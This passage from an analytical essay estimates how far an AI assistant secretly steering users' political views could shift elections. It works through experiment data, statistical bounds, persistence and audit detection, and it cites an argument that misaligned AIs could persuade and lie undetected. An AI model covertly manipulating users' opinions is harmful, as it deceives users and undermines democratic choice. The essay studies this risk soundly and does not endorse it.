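The economist Charles Manski's solution is to fill in the missing answers in the most extreme ways possible. For the upper bound, suppose that every missing person in the covert group ended up on the assistant's side and every missing person in the comparison group ended up on the other side. For the lower bound, suppose the reverse. Leaving sampling error aside, the bounds are

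upper: 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 100 = 19.8 points

lower: 0.81 × 1 − 0.19 × 100 = −18.2 points

Nobody believes either extreme. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried the same idea on surveys in 1953 and abandoned it because the results were often so conservative. It is still useful for showing how much of a conclusion rests on assumptions. We can also calculate how large the effect on the missing people would have to be for the true overall effect to reach 5 points. It would have to be (5 − 0.8) ÷ 0.19, or about 22 points, so covert remarks would have had to move them as much as an open conversation moved other people, which seems unlikely.

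Worst-case bounds are far wider without a randomised experiment. Suppose that 40% of people use an assistant, and that 60% of users and 50% of non-users support some policy. If everyone used it, support could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, because we don't know how the non-users would respond. If nobody used it, support could be from 30% to 70%. The effect therefore lies between −46 and 54 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide, however many people the researchers survey.

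The method also needs an outcome with a lowest and highest possible value. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) applies it to the value of families' farm animals in an evaluation of Progresa, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. Wealth has no natural maximum, so the paper replaces missing values with the lowest and highest values among families who answered, $0 and about $59,304. It also applies David Lee's narrower method, which assumes that the treatment can change people's willingness to answer in only one direction. Where response rates are equal, as in the UBI experiment, Lee's method leaves the estimate almost unchanged, but the result covers only people who would have answered whichever group they were in.

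Neither method accounts for people who never joined, and more than 99.9% of the voters Velez and colleagues invited did not. Worst-case bounds for everyone invited would run from almost −100 to almost 100 points, so any estimate for the whole electorate depends on assuming that participants respond much as other voters would.

### Breaking influence into parts

A single experiment can't measure everything that determines an assistant's effect on a population, but researchers can estimate the parts separately and multiply them:

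average shift = share of people using the assistant × chance of an opening × chance the assistant uses it × effect per exposure × persistence

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach. They borrow the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most AI experiments measure only acceptance. They estimate that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but would struggle to get enough voters to talk to a chatbot. A company that runs a popular assistant already has the users, but it still needs them to bring up a relevant subject.

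| Part | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share using the assistant | Surveys of the whole population | Figures go out of date within months |
| Chance of an opening | Companies' usage records | Depends on what counts as political |
| Chance the assistant uses it | Audits with test conversations | Show current behaviour, not what a company could order |
| Effect per exposure | Randomised conversations | Participants are paid to talk |
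| Persistence | Follow-up surveys | Many people drop out, and few studies last long |

About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the 2026 elections, according to an October survey of 5,273 people reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. A bound based on March's level of use would have been out of date by August. The share using any one assistant can be much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about 4% of American adults used Anthropic's Claude in a given week in April.

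Estimates of how often people talk politics with Claude differ about tenfold. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyzes Anthropic's data for April and May 2026, puts politics at about 0.5% of American conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives 5.75% for a week in September. The main reason for the difference is probably that the first figure covers conversations primarily about politics and public records, while the second covers any that touch on politics, public policy or social issues.

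Openings also become more common near a vote. The analysis of the spring data compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about a fifth. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% on elections or voting, with the latter share about ten times its September level.

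Audits can test whether an assistant uses its opportunities to influence users. Companies run some audits themselves. Anthropic, for instance, asked its models more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms to see whether they searched the web for current information. An audit for slant would use similar questions but score which way the answers lean. *AI Pandering* did something close to this with simulated users, and found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. But an audit that finds no slant today is little help in setting an upper bound on what a company could do deliberately. For that, researchers would have to assume that the assistant takes every opportunity to influence users, or give it hidden instructions to do so and count how often it tries.

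**The effect per exposure** varies with the model and the sample. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested single open conversations about UBI on 1,000 people from an online panel. One model moved attitudes by 0.56 SD and the other by 0.82, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation in the main experiment. The effect may also grow as models improve. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le then found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that newer models were more persuasive than standard adverts.

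**Persistence.** In one of the 2025 experiments, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. It moved average support for this and two related policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. After five weeks, 0.206 points (57%) of that effect remained.

Multiplying averages can mislead when the quantities are correlated. Suppose half of an assistant's users give it two openings each and shift by 4 points per opening, while the other half give it none and would not shift even if they did. The averages are one opening per user and 2 points per opening, which multiply to a shift of 2 points. But users in the first half shift by 8 points each, so the true average across all users is 4 points.

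Something like this could happen in real elections. Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. People also tend to have weak opinions about those lesser-known contests, and a chatbot may persuade them most easily there.

Openings also cluster among particular people. Each person in the covert group had about 65 conversations, and 3.4% of those conversations mentioned UBI. If the mentions had been spread at random, about 89% of the group would have seen at least one, but only 60% did. Measuring how many people an assistant reaches is therefore safer than estimating it from how often the assistant raises a subject.

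### From the experiment to an electorate

Suppose that 40% of voters use an assistant whose owner runs a covert campaign like the one on UBI. The estimate from the experiment already combines openings, the assistant's use of them and the effect on those it reached, so we only need to multiply by the share of users:

best estimate: 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 points

upper figure: 0.40 × 3.7 = 1.5 points

In a two-way vote, moving 1.5% of voters from one side to the other changes the gap by 3 percentage points. That could decide a close referendum, but not most.

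The calculation assumes that ordinary users would respond as the paid participants did, that the issue is as easy to influence as UBI, that the vote comes at the end of the eight weeks, and that non-users are unaffected. It also assumes a very popular assistant, or several companies pushing the same way. For an assistant used by 4% of voters, the best estimate falls to 0.04 points and the upper figure to 0.15.

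The covert assistant argued against each person's own view, so it argued against UBI with 903 people and for it with 519. If a company did this to everyone, much of the effect would cancel out in the national result. A company with a cause would argue the same side to everyone, including people who already agreed and could not move much further. About 60% of the covert group supported UBI at the start. If supporters didn't move at all and everyone else shifted by 1 point, a campaign for UBI would gain 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.16 points. The upper figure would be about 0.6 points. A campaign against UBI would have more people to convert. Hearing arguments for their own side might also keep some supporters from changing their minds, which would add to these figures, but the experiment can't show whether this happens.

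Openly persuading a few people can have more effect than covertly persuading many. An open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points, so an assistant could match a covert campaign that reached every voter by having such a conversation with only 5% of them. If the 8% who use chatbots for election information all heard the same side of an issue like UBI, the average shift would be about 1.7 points. For a presidential candidate it would be only about 0.1 points, because a chatbot arguing for one side moved American voting intentions by about 1.5 points. No company could do this to so many people without someone noticing, but if it happened just before a vote, the news might come out too late to matter.

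Persistence hardly matters at that stage either, because an effect that wears off in two weeks still lasts long enough to influence someone who is filling out a ballot. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* quotes a *New York Times* report from July 2026 about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out.

### When small effects add up

A company could also keep going for years. Suppose that each eight weeks of covert persuasion adds s to users' attitudes, and that a share r of whatever has built up survives the next eight weeks. The total is s after the first period, s + rs after the second and s + rs + r²s after the third. It approaches

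total = s ÷ (1 − r)

With s = 0.034 SD, the results depend heavily on r. The last column instead sets s to 0.069 SD, the upper end of the 95% interval.

| Share surviving each eight weeks | Total after 48 weeks, in SD | Eventual total | Eventual total, upper figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| One-half | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

If a third of the first effect survives, the campaign reaches nearly its full total within four months. If nine-tenths survives, it takes about a year to get halfway, and the total is eventually close to the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation. Doubling the first effect only doubles the total, whereas raising persistence from a third to nine-tenths multiplies it by almost seven. Persistence is therefore more important to measure than the first effect, and the follow-up survey that Velez and colleagues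 cancelled would have measured it.

Other experiments suggest that r is fairly low. Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which implies about 18% after eight weeks if it fades at a constant rate. The immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues implies about 41%. Those rates would put the total between 0.04 and 0.06 SD. But both experiments tested open conversations, and the effect of a passing remark may fade faster because people forget it sooner, or more slowly because they take longer to doubt it.

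The effect may not fade at a constant rate. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but the later British experiments found about 15% remaining after five to ten months. Some of the effect seems to fade quickly and the rest slowly. If 15% of each eight-week effect never faded, a covert campaign would add about 0.03 SD every year with no upper limit, and a follow-up after one month would not reveal this.

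On the other hand, the formula assumes that the tenth repetition of an argument works as well as the first. People who are already persuaded can't be persuaded again, and others may get bored or suspicious. The weekly surveys in the UBI experiment were too imprecise to show whether repetition becomes less effective.

Exposure can also sustain itself. On X, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. An assistant that recommends a partisan news site once may likewise influence what its user reads for years, and r could then be high even if people forgot everything the assistant told them. *AI Pandering* found that the chatbots recommended different news sources to users with different politics.

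### What carries over from earlier media

The 0.4-point figure in the worked example happens to match the lower estimate of Fox News's effect on the Republican vote. But people chose to watch Fox News and its editors chose the subjects, whereas an assistant's user chooses the subject and one company controls the answers.

That control is the clearest reason to expect more influence. Fox News needed years to persuade local cable companies to carry it, and no single editor chose what people saw over 3G, so the posts and videos pushed them in many directions. In an afternoon, a company could change how its assistant answers millions of people and make every answer lean the same way. The effects would then add up instead of canceling out as they would across thousands of websites.

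Competition limits this power, but perhaps not by much. A user who suspects one assistant can try another, and participants in the covert group were less willing to keep using theirs. But people can't leave because of a slant they haven't noticed. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that rival AIs may not protect people, since they may not be set up to catch each other's lies and debate between them may not reliably expose the truth. Assistants could also share a slant because their makers trained them on similar text.

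Conversations with an assistant are private, so an opponent cannot answer a misleading claim as a rival candidate can answer a television advert. They are also personal, though experiments so far have found that tailoring arguments adds very little. Auditors can still detect a campaign by holding conversations of their own. If an assistant raises a subject in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, an auditor who holds 87 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One mention would not prove a campaign, since an honest assistant may also bring up UBI. The auditor would have to show that the assistant raised UBI too often or favoured one side, which would take many more conversations, or questions about jobs and taxes that invite the subject.

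Users seem to get little protection from knowing that they are talking to a machine. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) supports this, and Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that admitted to being an AI. Orchinik and Rand's warning did halve the effect of persuasion, but it told people that an AI might have instructions to persuade them, which a label that only identifies the author does not.

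Training on users' approval could increase or reduce an assistant's influence. It encourages assistants to agree with users, which would reinforce users' existing views and push different users apart, and an average across all users would miss much of that influence. But it may discourage open campaigning. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that the assistant had answered with a covert mention of UBI and generated a second reply to each, using the instructions for open persuasion. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher. The gap came from the pairs where the open-persuasion reply raised UBI. In the 184 pairs where it did not, the two replies scored about the same, so training on approval might discourage open persuasion without removing covert persuasion.

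The last reason to expect less influence, and the best supported, is that political conversation is rare. This distinguishes assistants from television news, but not from social media. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* notes that Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds, almost the same as Anthropic's broad figure for Claude. The analysis concludes that a small share of a huge service can still matter. The deactivation experiments suggest less cause for alarm, because five weeks without Facebook barely changed most political attitudes, even just before an election.

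### The sceptical case and its limits

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that fears about AI and persuasion are likely to prove exaggerated. AI makes political content easier to produce, but a lack of content never kept people from changing their minds. Most people will still consume little political news, and AI is more likely to reinforce their habits than to transform them. Lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

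Many specialists are more worried. In a large survey cited in *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. But the field evidence so far favours the sceptics, since the covert campaign had little effect even on an issue where opinions should be easy to change. Velez and colleagues add that persuasion experiments have long found larger effects than appear in the real world.

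The best reply, which also applied to the deactivation experiments, is that trials comparing individuals in the same society miss equilibrium effects. The people in the UBI experiment were a tiny fraction of the voters in three states, so if the assistant persuaded someone who then persuaded a sister or a colleague, the researchers would almost never have recorded the second person's change of mind. Suppose that every ten people persuaded by an assistant persuade five others, who persuade two or three more, and so on. The total effect would then be double the direct one. In the worked example, the best estimate would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 points and the upper figure from 1.5 to 3. Nobody has measured this multiplier for AI assistants.

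Other equilibrium effects don't depend on users being persuaded. If journalists research articles with an assistant and politicians draft speeches with it, its slant reaches people who have never used it, including everyone in a trial's control group. The essay on misaligned AIs goes further, arguing that an AI could influence a person's allies and most of the information that person sees, so avoiding AI might not help.

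This reply shows that individual trials put an upper bound only on the direct effect, but not that the indirect effects are large or point the same way. When Grok began talking about South Africa, for example, the press coverage warned far more people than the replies could have persuaded. Researchers can test part of the claim, because conversations between neighbours should produce differences between communities that use an assistant a lot and those that use it little. They could give an assistant slanted on a harmless subject to volunteers throughout some randomly chosen towns and a balanced one to volunteers in others, then survey people in both groups of towns who had used neither. This experiment would not detect a change in national politics that reached every town equally.

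The sceptics make an exception for governments. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* warns that a state that controls AI development could build its preferred narratives into the technology. People in such a country might have no rival assistant and no independent auditors to warn them. Mobile internet reduced governments' popularity most where it carried criticism that the press could not print. A state-controlled assistant that replaced open web search in those places could undo that effect. A trial comparing two versions of the assistant would not detect this if both left out the same news.
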